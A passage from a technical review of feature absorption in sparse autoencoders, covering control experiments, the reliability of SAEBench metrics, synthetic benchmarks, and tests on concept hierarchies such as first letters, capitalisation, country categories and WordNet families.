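| Chance alignment | Many unrelated latents each contribute a little along the probe | Repeat the measurement with random directions or shuffled decoders |
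| A feature spread over many latents | Latents outside the main set share the feature on most tokens | Count only tokens where one latent dominates, then ablate that latent |
| A poor probe | The reference direction includes something besides the parent | Test the probe on kinds of words missing from its training set |
| No latent for the parent | The main latents contribute almost nothing, so other latents make up most of the total | Report how well the main latents detect the feature |

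Chance alignment is a particular concern under SAEBench's published defaults, which count every positive contribution. The simplest control is to repeat the measurement with a random direction in place of the probe, which estimates how much "absorption" appears when the direction has no meaning. This may underestimate chance alignment for a real probe, because SAE latents concentrate on directions in which activations vary, and a probe for a real concept probably overlaps with those more than a random direction does. A probe for an unrelated but equally common property would be a stricter control.

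Another option is to damage the SAE and see whether the score changes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin made two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. One had shuffled decoder directions, so each latent fired on the same inputs but added another latent's direction. The other had random weights and almost the same L0 as the original. On sparse probing with five latents, accuracy was 0.858 for the original SAE, 0.857 for the shuffled one and 0.744 for the random one. Sparse probing uses only the latents' activations, so it can't detect a broken decoder. On RAVEL's disentanglement score, which does depend on the decoder, the original scored 0.70 and both damaged SAEs scored 0.29.

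Chanin did not run these controls on absorption, and the shuffled decoder would need a small change. Shuffling every direction would also scramble the main latents, so their contributions along the probe would drop to around zero and the projection score would rise towards 1. Shuffling only the latents outside the main set avoids this, because the main latents keep their contributions while the others align with the probe only by chance. If an SAE scored 0.30 and its shuffled version scored 0.20, about two-thirds of the score could be explained without absorption.

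A third control is an SAE that can't learn absorption. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values. On sparse probing with five latents, the frozen SAEs scored within 3–8% of the trained ones. In an SAE with a frozen decoder, the "short" latent can't add the "starts with S" direction to its own decoder direction. If such an SAE had about the same absorption score as a trained one, the score would be poor evidence that the trained SAE had learned absorption.

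Researchers can also randomise the hierarchy. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues replaced a concept's true children with children from other families, keeping the family size the same where possible. They did this 500 times, using families they had not used to develop their statistics. On the two main statistics, none of the random groupings matched the real one. On a third, many did at least as well as the real one (p = 0.108), so that statistic gave little evidence of a real hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues define absorption differently from Chanin and colleagues, but the control would work for either definition.

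A feature spread over many latents is harder to classify because several latents can also absorb a feature together. Requiring one latent to dominate excludes most cases of spreading but also misses shared absorption. Ablating the dominant latent then tests whether the model relies on it. Removing the probe's direction from that latent and ablating it again, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short", tests whether the ablation's effect comes from the parent's direction.

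A poor probe can raise the absorption score of a perfect SAE. Suppose researchers train an "is an animal" probe on a list that consists mostly of pets. The probe's direction will include some of "is a pet", so a correct latent for pets will seem to supply part of the animal feature. The researchers would have to test the probe on wild animals, rather than more pets, to find the problem. For spelling, researchers can take an equivalent precaution by keeping all variants of a word, such as "short" and "SHORT", on the same side of the train-test split.

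Finally, the SAE may have no latent for the parent, as in some of the very sparse ReLU SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. K-sparse probing still selects the best latent available as the main one. If that latent contributes 0.2 along the probe and dozens of others together contribute 1.8, the token's absorption score is 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.2) = 0.90. According to Chanin and colleagues in *Feature Hedging*, SAEBench's absorption test also reports how well the single best latent detects each first letter and how many latents share the letter. A high absorption score with a poor detection score suggests that the SAE had no letter latent to absorb from.

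### Two measures disagree about capital letters

In an August 2026 blog post, kubadvorak applied both a projection measure and the ablation measure to capitalisation instead of spelling, and the two measures gave conflicting results. The post is self-published, with public code, and its main result covers only whether a token is capitalised. Capitalisation forms a hierarchy with words, as first letters do. If a latent for "London" supplies the "is capitalised" direction, the general latent for capital letters can stay off.

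kubadvorak's replication on first letters, described earlier, gave a mean rate of 0.032. The rates were about a third of SAEBench's for JumpReLU SAEs. kubadvorak attributes this to better training of the Gemma Scope SAEs, though a difference in how the two tests count absorption could also explain it.

The same measurement on last letters gave a curve of similar shape, with higher rates than for first letters at medium and high L0. Absorption therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to the start of a word. But identifying last letters is still a spelling task, so it can't show whether the measures work on other kinds of properties.

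For that, kubadvorak tried capitalisation, words written entirely in capitals, and common suffixes, all of which a program can label from the token's text. Only capitalisation had enough tokens for a useful estimate. The others had between 9 and 33 tokens, and kubadvorak treats those results as anecdotal.

| Measure | Capitalisation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, one dominant latent | 0.12 of 130 tokens (95% interval 0.077 to 0.191) | 0.03 for random directions (0.014 to 0.081); 0.53 for spelling |
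| Ablation, Gemma 2 2B | 0 of 727 tokens | |
| Ablation, Gemma 2 9B | 0 of 273 tokens | 0.045 for spelling at the same layer and L0 |

A projection rate of 0.12 corresponds to 16 tokens, compared with about 4 for random directions. If the tokens were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in a hundred. A vocabulary contains many related words, so the tokens probably aren't fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker. Even if the excess is real, it amounts to about 12 tokens.

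The ablation result is clearer, with no cases found in either model. When a test finds no cases among *n* tokens, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, which is 0.4% for the smaller model and 1.1% for the larger one. Absorption that the ablation measure can detect is therefore rare or absent for capitalisation in these SAEs.

Poor performance on the task probably doesn't explain why ablation found no cases among the 273 capitalisation tokens. Ablation has little to detect when the model's answers are poor, but Gemma 2 9B judged capitalisation correctly 91% of the time. When kubadvorak weakened the spelling prompts until the model's accuracy fell to about the same level, the ablation rate for spelling was still between 0.017 and 0.035. Even at the lowest of these rates, we'd expect between four and five cases among the capitalisation tokens, and the chance of finding none would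 be about 1%.

The spelling rate of 0.045 at the same layer and L0 shows that ablation works at that layer, at least for spelling, so a failure of ablation there is a less likely explanation.

For the projection measure in this comparison, kubadvorak counted tokens on which a single latent outside the main set dominated, rather than using SAEBench's default fractional score. The dominance ratio was 3, which presumably means that the latent's contribution had to be at least three times the next largest. SAEBench's full-absorption score also depends on one important latent, but that latent must account for at least 40% of the activation's projection. A latent that supplied 15% when the next supplied 4% would pass the ratio test but fail the 40% test. If the top two latents supplied 45% and 40%, the larger would pass the 40% test but fail the ratio test.

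The post's title is a question about whether the standard metric over-reports absorption, but we can't tell from the rate of 0.12 whether either of SAEBench's own scores does. Someone would have to run the default score to check, but it might exaggerate absorption even more if capitalisation is spread over many latents, because it includes the small contributions that a dominance rule leaves out.

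### Over-reporting or missed absorption

kubadvorak concludes that the projection measure over-reports. Capitalisation is common and goes together with many other things, such as names and the starts of sentences, so an SAE may spread it over several latents. On some tokens, one of these latents will contribute much more than the next, even though it has not taken over from a general capitalisation latent. The low projection rate fits this account, since it is less than a quarter of the rate for spelling and not far above the rate for random directions.

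However, the ablation measure might be missing real absorption. It detects a latent only if the model's answer to the prompt depends on that latent at that layer. A "London" latent could supply the capitalisation direction while the model answered another way, perhaps by recognising the word itself. Switching the latent off would then change nothing, but a person using the SAE to find capitalised words would still miss "London", so the projection measure would be right for their purpose.

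The controls don't rule this out. Attention may move information away from the word at different layers for different tasks. If the model moved capitalisation before the tested layer and spelling after it, ablation would work for spelling but find nothing for capitalisation. Matching the two tasks for accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a model can be equally good at both while using different layers. The threshold could also be too high for capitalisation. Chanin and colleagues chose a lead of 1.0 logits by inspecting prompts with 26 possible answers, and the effects may be smaller when the model only has to say whether a word is capitalised.

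We could test this by switching off the main capitalisation latents on words where they do fire. If the model's answers got much worse, we'd know it uses the feature at this layer, and the zeros would be strong evidence that no other latent takes the place of the main ones. If the answers stayed the same, the zeros would be uninformative. We could also ablate the dominant latent on each of the 16 tokens that the projection measure counted.

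Without those tests, over-reporting seems somewhat more likely for capitalisation, mainly because the projection rate is so close to the level for random directions. This argument doesn't apply to spelling, where the projection rate of 0.53 is far above 0.03 and ablation also finds some cases. Even so, when kubadvorak varied the spelling prompts, the projection rate was about 20 times the highest ablation rate, although the two rates may have been calculated over different sets of tokens. A projection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model relies on an absorbing latent, even where absorption clearly occurs.

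kubadvorak is open about the limits of the study. Capitalisation is the only property with enough data, and all the SAEs come from one family and one training recipe. The post also doesn't show a case in which trusting the projection measure led someone to a wrong conclusion about a model. kubadvorak plans to add a second property and either TopK or Matryoshka SAEs.

### Counting missed firings directly

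The disagreement is hard to settle in a language model because nobody knows its true features. With artificial data, researchers choose the features, so they can check on every input whether a latent should have fired. The examples discussed so far had four features, or twelve at most. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

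Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top and three levels below it, and every feature above the bottom level has four children:

128 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 10,880

To generate an activation, the program draws which features are present and how strong each one is. It then sets a child to zero if its parent is absent and keeps at most one child of any parent. The activation is the sum

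a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where cᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. On average, 34 features are present at once. Some are present on up to 40% of inputs and others on as few as 0.05%, roughly as word frequencies vary in natural text.

A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. The child's latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so full absorption is probably easier here than in the four-feature example, where only the parent's strength varied.

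Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on this data. They matched each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction, then calculated the latent's precision and recall in detecting that feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, tested on the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. As in language models, SAEs with a higher L0 missed fewer cases but had more false positives.

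In SynthSAEBench every feature is a single direction, and the SAE latents still miss cases that a simple probe detects. This answers the objection that SAEs might have poor recall on language models only because the models don't represent concepts as single directions.

The ranking of designs also resembles the one from absorption scores. Matryoshka SAEs detected features best despite mediocre reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but detected features poorly. *Tree SAE* found the same contrast on GPT-2 small, where Matching Pursuit had more absorption than TopK. Matryoshka also came first with deeper trees that had two children per parent and six levels below the top, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on one shape of hierarchy.

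Mean recall counts every kind of miss, not only those caused by absorption. With four times as many features as latents, some latents probably mix several features. Weak features can also get lost among the small overlaps between other features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more, F1 fell for every design, although the hierarchy had not changed.

To isolate absorption, one could compare a parent latent's recall with and without a child present:

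recall gap = recall when no child is present − recall when a child is present

Suppose the latent for "animal" fires on 95% of inputs that contain an animal of no particular kind, but on only 60% of inputs that contain a dog. This 35-point gap is too large to come from a threshold that is slightly too high, especially if the animal feature is equally strong in both groups. The researcher, who knows the "animal" direction exactly, would next check whether the "dog" latent's decoder contains it. Neither step needs a probe or a prompt. SynthSAEBench supplies all the data for both steps, but its standard scores average over inputs with and without child features such as "dog".

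The recommended width may also limit how much absorption the benchmark can reveal. In the reliability study, Chanin assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. These would include all 2,688 features in the top three levels of the trees but only 1,408 of the 8,192 at the bottom. About five-sixths of the parents just above the bottom level would have no child with its own latent, so nothing could absorb them. A wider SAE would learn more of these children and might show more absorption, as wider SAEs tend to in language models.

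Artificial data also can't show how common absorption is in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess the number of features, the strength of their correlations and the shape of the hierarchy. In their data, a child feature's direction is unrelated to its siblings' directions, which may not be true of dog breeds in a language model. They describe the benchmark as a minimum test, arguing that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to do better when they don't.

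### How reliable are the other SAEBench metrics?

Chanin used SynthSAEBench in a wider study of whether SAEBench's scores can be trusted. The study applies three kinds of test to six metrics.

The first test measured noise by running each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. Chanin changed only the random seed, so any difference between runs came from the metric. The sae-probes metric, a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets, varied by about 0.2% of its mean. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents for one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work. It varied by 23% when it switched off 50 latents.

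The second test compares scores with true quality for 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to SAEs whose latents matched the true features. TPP scores at the usual setting had almost no correlation with this match. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) is meant to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. It ranked an artificial SAE with perfect latents below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When SCR switched off 500 latents instead of 10, better SAEs tended to get lower scores (rank correlation −0.64).

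The third test follows SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP got worse as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the four designs by more than random variation, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics tested.

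This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs. Their strong results on changing one concept without affecting others suggested that less absorption was worth some extra hedging, but some of those results came from SCR. SynthSAEBench provides better support because it compares latents directly with the true features.

Chanin left absorption out of the study because the metric diagnoses one specific failure and isn't a general measure of quality. That is reasonable, but the study therefore gives no estimate of the noise in absorption scores. This noise can't be inferred from the other metrics, because theirs ranged from 0.1% to 39% of the mean on the same SAE.

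The same method would work for absorption. For two SAEs with one run each, Chanin calculates the smallest reliable difference as

minimum difference ≈ 3.93 × s

where *s* is the standard deviation over five runs on one SAE. For absorption, a new seed would change the split of the tokens, the probes and possibly the choice of main latents. If *s* were 0.005, two SAEs would need to differ by about 0.02. If it were 0.01, they would need to differ by about 0.04, which is more than seven of the eight gaps between AbsTopK and TopK. At SAEBench's published running times, five complete runs would take about five hours on one consumer graphics card, including five rounds of set-up.

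Low noise would show only that the score is repeatable. To test whether it measures absorption, researchers could calculate the projection score for SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench and compare it with the recall gap for the same parents. They could also calculate the score twice, once with a trained probe and once with the parent's true direction, to see how much of it comes from errors in the probe.

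## Other known hierarchies: entity categories, concept families and WordNet

Papers tend to explain absorption with everyday categories but measure it on spelling. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) illustrates it with India and Asia, and Karvonen and colleagues use pig and mammal or red and colour, but both papers measure absorption on first letters. According to kubadvorak, Chanin and colleagues asked for tests on something other than identifying characters. kubadvorak's test on capitalisation gave conflicting results, as described earlier. Other groups have tried categories closer to the everyday examples, but their scores are comparable with the spelling scores only if the categories suit the measures.

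### What a hierarchy needs

The two main measures carry over to a new hierarchy if it meets these conditions:

1. Every case of a child is also a case of the parent.
2. The parent has many children that the model reads as single tokens.
3. A probe detects the parent even on children missing from its training set.
4. The negative examples differ from the positive ones only in lacking the parent.
5. For the ablation rate, the model can reliably answer a prompt about the parent with one token.

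The first condition has to hold in the model as well as in the world. India is always in Asia, but a model reading about an Indian restaurant in Leeds may not represent the continent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs trained on images and required the parent's latent to fire whenever a child's does. They also wanted it to fire at least as strongly as the child's, but only on average, because one can recognise a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash. Absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies in the SAEs they tested. The parent's latent sometimes switched off and sometimes only weakened as the child's grew stronger.

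The number of children matters because of the 0.03 rule for choosing main latents. Suppose a parent has *N* equally common children, and its latent never fires on a wrong token but misses exactly one child. Its F1 is (2N − 2) / (2N − 1). Adding the missed child's own latent raises F1 to 1, a gain of

1 / (2N − 1)

This gain exceeds 0.03 if *N* is 17 or less, so the child's latent joins the main set and the test counts the gap as harmless splitting. The test can therefore detect absorption by one child only if the parent has at least 18 equally common children.

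Poorly chosen negative examples cause a different error. If researchers train an "is in Asia" probe on Asian countries and random words, the probe will mostly learn to detect countries. A latent for countries in general would then account for much of the probe's direction and could count as absorbing, even though it isn't specific to Asia. Countries on other continents are better negatives.

### India, pig and red

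The three textbook examples meet these conditions to different degrees.

| | India and Asia | Pig and mammal | Red and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Russia and Turkey lie on two continents | "Pig iron" is not an animal | "Red tape" is not a colour |
| Ambiguous children | "Jordan", "Georgia" | "Seal", "bat", "mole" | "Orange", "rose", "violet" |
| Number of children | A few dozen | Thousands of species, but far fewer everyday names | About a dozen common words |
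| Good negatives | Countries elsewhere | Birds, fish and reptiles | Other words for appearance, such as "shiny" |
| Prompt for ablation | "India is on the continent of" | A choice between mammal, bird and fish | A choice between colour, shape and size |

India and Asia is probably the best of the three. The colour hierarchy has too few children. With 12 equally common colour words, adding a latent for "red" that had taken over from the colour latent on that word would raise F1 by 0.043, so the "red" latent would be counted in the main set and the absorption would be missed.

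Ambiguous words can create false misses. If the labels treat every "orange" as a colour, a colour latent that correctly stays off for the fruit is counted as a miss. Discarding tokens that the probe gets wrong removes some of these errors, but a probe trained on the same labels may learn to classify the fruit as a colour too. Labelling whole sentences avoids the problem but takes much longer.

When a country's name spans several tokens, the last token is the natural place to read the activation, because at "Sri" the model has not yet received "Lanka". Researchers can also drop such names, but this biases the sample. Single-token names are usually common, and an SAE is more likely to have a separate latent for a common name, so the remaining countries could show more absorption than the ones left out.

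Parts of speech are harder, since a word like "run" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. kubadvorak notes that work on feature hedging has probed parts of speech, though not with the absorption measures. Professions look more promising, since many, such as "nurse" and "lawyer", have short names, and words like "neighbour" and "cousin" would be reasonable negatives. SAEBench already has labelled texts about professions, but it uses them for other metrics.

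### From labels to a score for Asia

Here is how researchers could calculate a projection score for Asia. All the numbers are invented.

1. List the Asian countries with single-token names, leaving out those that span two continents or have another common meaning. Suppose 25 remain. Choose 50 countries elsewhere as negatives.
2. Put each name at the end of 40 neutral sentences, such as "The report was about India", and record the activation at the name. This gives 1,000 Asian cases.
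3. Train the probe five times. Leave out a different fifth of the countries each time, and use each probe only on the countries it hasn't seen. The probe applied to "India" then can't have learned anything from sentences about India.
4. Choose the main latents. Suppose one latent fires on 23 of the Asian countries and no others, but misses India and China. Its F1 is 0.958. Adding the latent for India would raise F1 by only 0.021, so it stays outside the main set, and so does the latent for China.
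5. Score each case. On "India", the activation's projection on the probe is 8. The main latent contributes 0 and the India latent contributes 5, or 62% of the projection, which passes the stricter threshold of 40%. The score is 5 / (5 + 0) = 1. Suppose "China" also scores 1 and the other 23 countries score 0.

The average is 2 / 25 = 0.08.

This average weights every country equally, much as the spelling test does with every token in the vocabulary. If India and China each accounted for a quarter of the mentions of Asian countries in ordinary text, averaging over mentions would give the same SAE a score of 0.50.

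Choosing the main latents on ordinary text would change the result again. The Asia latent would have a recall of only 0.50 on that text, and adding the latents for China and India would raise F1 from 0.67 to 1. Both would therefore join the main set, and the absorption score would drop to 0. A paper that reports absorption for a category therefore needs to specify how often each child appears in the data used for choosing latents and in the data used for scoring.

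To measure the ablation rate, the researchers could use the prompt "India is on the continent of" and compare the logit for Asia with the mean logit for Europe and Africa. A second ablation like the one for "short" would show whether any effect comes from the Asia direction or from the country's identity.

### Ten concept families in GPT-2

Seyed Arshan Dalili and Mehrdad Mahdavi extended the projection measures to categories in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their proposed design, SASA, uses groups of decoder directions as units instead of single directions. The main version has 4,096 groups of six directions and keeps the 20 groups that respond most strongly to each token. They reasoned that some features need more than one dimension. For example, the months form a ring in Mistral-7B's activations, and an ordinary SAE has to cover the ring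 with many separate latents.

The ten families were weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals, with 4 to 16 members each. Dalili and Mahdavi collected the words from natural text in Pile-10k, a sample of a large text collection, instead of writing prompts, and recorded activations from GPT-2 small. For each family, they trained a linear probe on half of the examples to distinguish members from background tokens, and tested it on the other half. They kept the 0.03 rule and the stricter absorption thresholds from their spelling test, and scored each SASA group as one unit.

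The table shows mean absorption in per cent for SAEs with 24,576 decoder directions, averaged over three training runs. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka are ordinary SAEs with one direction per latent.

| L0 | Test | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Letters | 11.6 | 9.1 | 17.9 | 10.7 |
| 60 | Families | 49.2 | 48.8 | 32.0 | 5.5 |
| 120 | Letters | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
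| 120 | Families | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| 240 | Letters | 23.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 | 21.5 |
| 240 | Families | 54.3 | 65.9 | 59.4 | 45.7 |

SASA has the least absorption on concept families at every L0, and the least on first letters at L0s of 120 and 240. The ordinary SAEs rank differently on the two tests. At an L0 of 120, Matryoshka has the most absorption on letters but the least of the ordinary designs on families. Dalili and Mahdavi compared all four designs on both tests at nine combinations of width and L0. Among the ordinary designs, Matryoshka never had the lowest score on letters, but it had the lowest score on families in four of the nine combinations.

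Some of these differences could be noise. At an L0 of 120, the family scores for TopK had a standard deviation of 18 points across the three runs, three times the 6-point gap between TopK and Matryoshka. But Matryoshka's clear disadvantage on letters doesn't carry over to families, so a ranking based on spelling may not hold for other categories.

The letter scores conflict with earlier results. Matryoshka has more absorption than TopK here, but it had less in SAEBench and in *Tree SAE*, which, like this comparison, used GPT-2 small. Mean absorption on letters also rises with L0 for all four designs in the table, whereas Karvonen et al. and Chanin et al. found that it falls. Differences in the layer, training recipe or thresholds could be responsible. It would be unwise to draw conclusions about Matryoshka from this comparison until the cause is known.

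The scores depend on the minimum cosine similarity required between a latent and the probe, which is 0.025 for full absorption and 0.1 for the mean score. On letters at an L0 of 60, TopK has a full-absorption score of 22.0% and a mean score of 11.6%. With the same threshold, the mean should be at least as high as the full-absorption score, because each fully absorbed token should contribute 1 to it. Much of the full absorption must therefore involve latents with cosines between 0.025 and 0.1, which the mean score excludes.

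### Absorption or splitting?

Ordinary SAEs score around 50% on the ten families, even though each family has fewer than 18 members. If the members were equally common and each had its own clean latent, the 0.03 rule should have put those latents in the main set, leaving little to count as absorption. The selection may have stopped before reaching all of these latents, since one unhelpful latent in the ranking can end it. Some members may also have been much rarer than others, or other latents that fire in the same contexts may have contributed along the probe direction.

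Dalili and Mahdavi's explanation suggests another reading. If weekdays form a ring, an SAE might have seven weekday latents and no general one. The score would be high because the test selected only some of the seven as main latents. This would be splitting, and someone inspecting the latents could recognise each as a weekday detector. The full-absorption scores for families at an L0 of 120 (25–30% for ordinary SAEs and 10.9% for SASA) don't show which reading is right, because a missed weekday latent could also produce full absorption.

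SASA's advantage on families also depends on scoring each group of directions as one unit. A group of six directions can cover several weekdays, so fewer weekdays fall outside the main set. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's 46.4%, while letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%. A useful control would be to sort an ordinary SAE's latents into groups of six after training and score those groups in the same way.

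Merging related latents could reduce absorption but lose the differences between them. Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether the member of a family could be identified from the units that detect the family. With at most six decoder directions per family, a classifier identified the member 86.2% of the time for SASA and 68.9% for BatchTopK, the best ordinary SAE. SASA's groups therefore keep much of the detail, but it reconstructed activations slightly less well, with 98.7% loss recovered compared with 99.6–99.7% for the others. Training also differed slightly, since only SASA used normalised inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start.

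### Places, species and prefixes

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tested whether a parent concept's latent survives as SAEs get wider. They used hierarchies of places, species and word prefixes, and trained SAEs on two embedding models. These models turn a whole text into one vector, so a multi-token name such as "Sri Lanka" produces a single activation rather than one per token.

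Each labelled concept's F1 was measured on test examples, using the latent and firing threshold that did best on training examples. The SAEs ranged in width from 512 to 131,072 latents. Average F1 was highest at a width of about 65,000 or 131,000 at every level of all three hierarchies, for parents as well as children. This seems to contradict SAEBench, where wider SAEs had more absorption.

The prefix "a" helps explain the difference. The table shows what share of the words with each two-letter prefix activated the latent for "a".

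| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At a width of 2,048, the latent for "a" misses most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". This is absorption in the usual sense, because separate latents fire on those words instead and their decoder directions mix the direction for the longer prefix with the direction for "a". The decoder direction of the "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 of the "ab" direction plus 0.36 of the "a" direction, with both reference directions taken from the latents of the largest SAE. In that largest SAE, "a" again has a good latent.

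Peng and colleagues explain the sequence with a family of three features: pet, dog and cat. An SAE with one latent for the family learns a blend that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on both animals. It needs three latents to represent each feature separately. They prove that sufficiently large dictionaries recover parents and children, but the proof assumes that the SAE uses the right number of latents per input.

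Sparsity seems to matter more than width in this experiment. Peng and colleagues used 32 latents per text for the smaller SAEs and 128 for the two largest. The dip disappeared when they used 128 for smaller SAEs as well. SAEBench compared widths at similar L0 values, so both sets of results can be right. Widening an SAE without raising L0 tends to increase absorption, while raising both may restore the parent feature.

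Results on Gemma 2 2B support this. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang and colleagues treated each letter as a parent and measured how often its latent fired when a latent for a narrower case, such as "st" for "s", fired. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the figure rose from 0.41 at an L0 of 40 to 0.91 at an L0 of 160. An SAE with only 4,000 latents reached 0.65 at an L0 of 40.

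For places and species, Peng and colleagues report only how well the best latent detects each concept. A low F1 for "Asia" could come from absorption, from a poor latent or from a model that represents continents weakly. To identify absorption, someone would still have to check whether the latents for particular countries contain the Asia direction. Embedding models may also differ from the language models in the other studies, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

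### WordNet and a different kind of absorption

WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with apple under fruit, for example. Zhang and colleagues, a separate group, used it in *HiPACE* to study SAEs for Pythia-160m. They use "absorption" to mean that a shared parent direction replaces the children's directions, not that the parent's latent has gaps.

Their theory compares the loss for the two ways to represent an activation with *k* children of one parent present at once. Each child is the parent's direction plus its own component of length α. The loss includes a penalty λ for every latent that fires.

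- With one latent per child, reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λk.
- With only a parent latent, the SAE loses the children's own parts and the cost is α²k + λ.

The parent latent is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With three children present and α = 1, the threshold is 1.5. With one child present, using the parent latent is never better, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents and still loses detail. A token such as "short" contains only one child of "starts with S", so this theory explains little about the spelling task.

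Zhang and colleagues distinguish three notions of absorption. The table paraphrases them.

| Notion | Question | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Does the SAE contain a latent aligned with the parent? | HiPACE's theory |
| Per-sample firing | Does a child's latent fire when several children are present? | HiPACE's first measure on real SAEs, approximately |
| Subset skipping | Does a latent fire on every case of its concept, or skip some? | The spelling measures |

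An SAE can score at opposite extremes on HiPACE and the spelling measures. If a single fruit latent fires on every fruit and individual fruits have no latents of their own, HiPACE counts complete absorption. The spelling measures would count none, because the parent latent never fails to fire. Matryoshka training reduced absorption in SAEBench, but the *HiPACE* theory predicts that it lowers the threshold for absorption to α². Zhang and colleagues point out that these two results don't conflict, since they concern different notions of absorption.

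#### The preregistered measure

Zhang and colleagues preregistered the measure and pass mark for their first test on a real model. They took 50 WordNet families with 4 to 10 single-token children, ran prompts that each named one child, and recorded which latent fired most strongly. For each family, they found the latent that was most often the strongest, and defined absorption as the share of prompts on which it was strongest. They expected families with a lower threshold to have more absorption, and set the pass mark at a rank correlation of −0.6 or below.

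The correlation was +0.41. Family size caused much of the problem. Even if every child in a family of size *K* had its own top latent, the most common one would be the top latent on 1/K of the prompts, so a family of four would score at least 25%, while a family of ten could score 10%. The estimated threshold also falls with family size, because Zhang and colleagues put *K* in place of *k*, making the factor K / (K − 1) 1.33 for four children and 1.11 for ten. Small families therefore tend to have both higher thresholds and higher absorption scores, which produces a positive correlation even without any absorption.

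After Zhang and colleagues subtracted 1/K from the scores, the correlations dropped to nearly zero. So family size can explain the wrong sign, but correcting for it didn't reveal the predicted effect. In a replication on Pythia-410m, at a different point in the network, the correlation was +0.49. They attribute this to family size too, but report that controlling for it changed the correlation by at most 0.05, so the explanation doesn't seem to fit the larger model.

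Any measure that scores a family by its most common latent has this baseline of 1/K. To correct for it, researchers can subtract 1/K, compare only families of the same size, or repeat the measurement on random groups as large as the family.

#### The decoder measure

Zhang and colleagues then developed a measure that ignores which latents fire and looks only at decoder directions:

gap = parent's match − average match of the children

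Each match is based on the similarity between a direction estimated from the model's activations and the SAE's decoder directions. As the parent, they used the family's average direction at layer 6 and the main direction in which its members vary at layer 11. They chose these versions using the original 50 families, froze the procedure, and tested it on families they had not used. The table shows the correlation between the gap and the estimated threshold, controlling for family size.

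| Layer | Original families | New families | Number of new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

The new families are good evidence that the pattern is real, even though the measure came after a failed prediction. The pattern was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

It's less clear that the pattern comes from a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Once family size is controlled for, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the children differ from one another. If the children of a family have very similar activations, an SAE's decoder directions may match the shared direction well simply because there is little else to match. The randomised families described earlier probably don't rule this out, because the children in those families are unrelated and so only loosely grouped.

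An intervention didn't distinguish the parent's direction from a child's either. Adding the parent's direction at layer 6 raised the model's preference for the parent category by 0.0523 logits, and adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect, so the family's directions influence the model, but the result doesn't show that the parent has its own direction.

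The decoder gap doesn't measure when a latent fires, so it can't show whether a "fruit" latent misses pears. An SAE could have a decoder direction that matches "fruit" perfectly and an encoder that doesn't activate the latent for half of all fruit.

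## Looking for absorption when the hierarchy is unknown

Researchers know the parents and children for spelling, places and WordNet nouns before they examine the SAE, but they don't know them for most latents. Someone who finds a latent for deception, for example, has no list of the kinds of deception the model distinguishes, so they can't check whether the latent fires on each kind. They would have to find the children in the SAE itself.

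### Co-firing loses the worst cases

If one concept always comes with another, their latents should fire together. Researchers therefore look for pairs of latents in which

P(parent's latent fires | child's latent fires)

is close to 1. For "starts with S" and "short", this probability is 1 in an SAE without absorption. Under full absorption it is 0, because the S latent never fires on "short".

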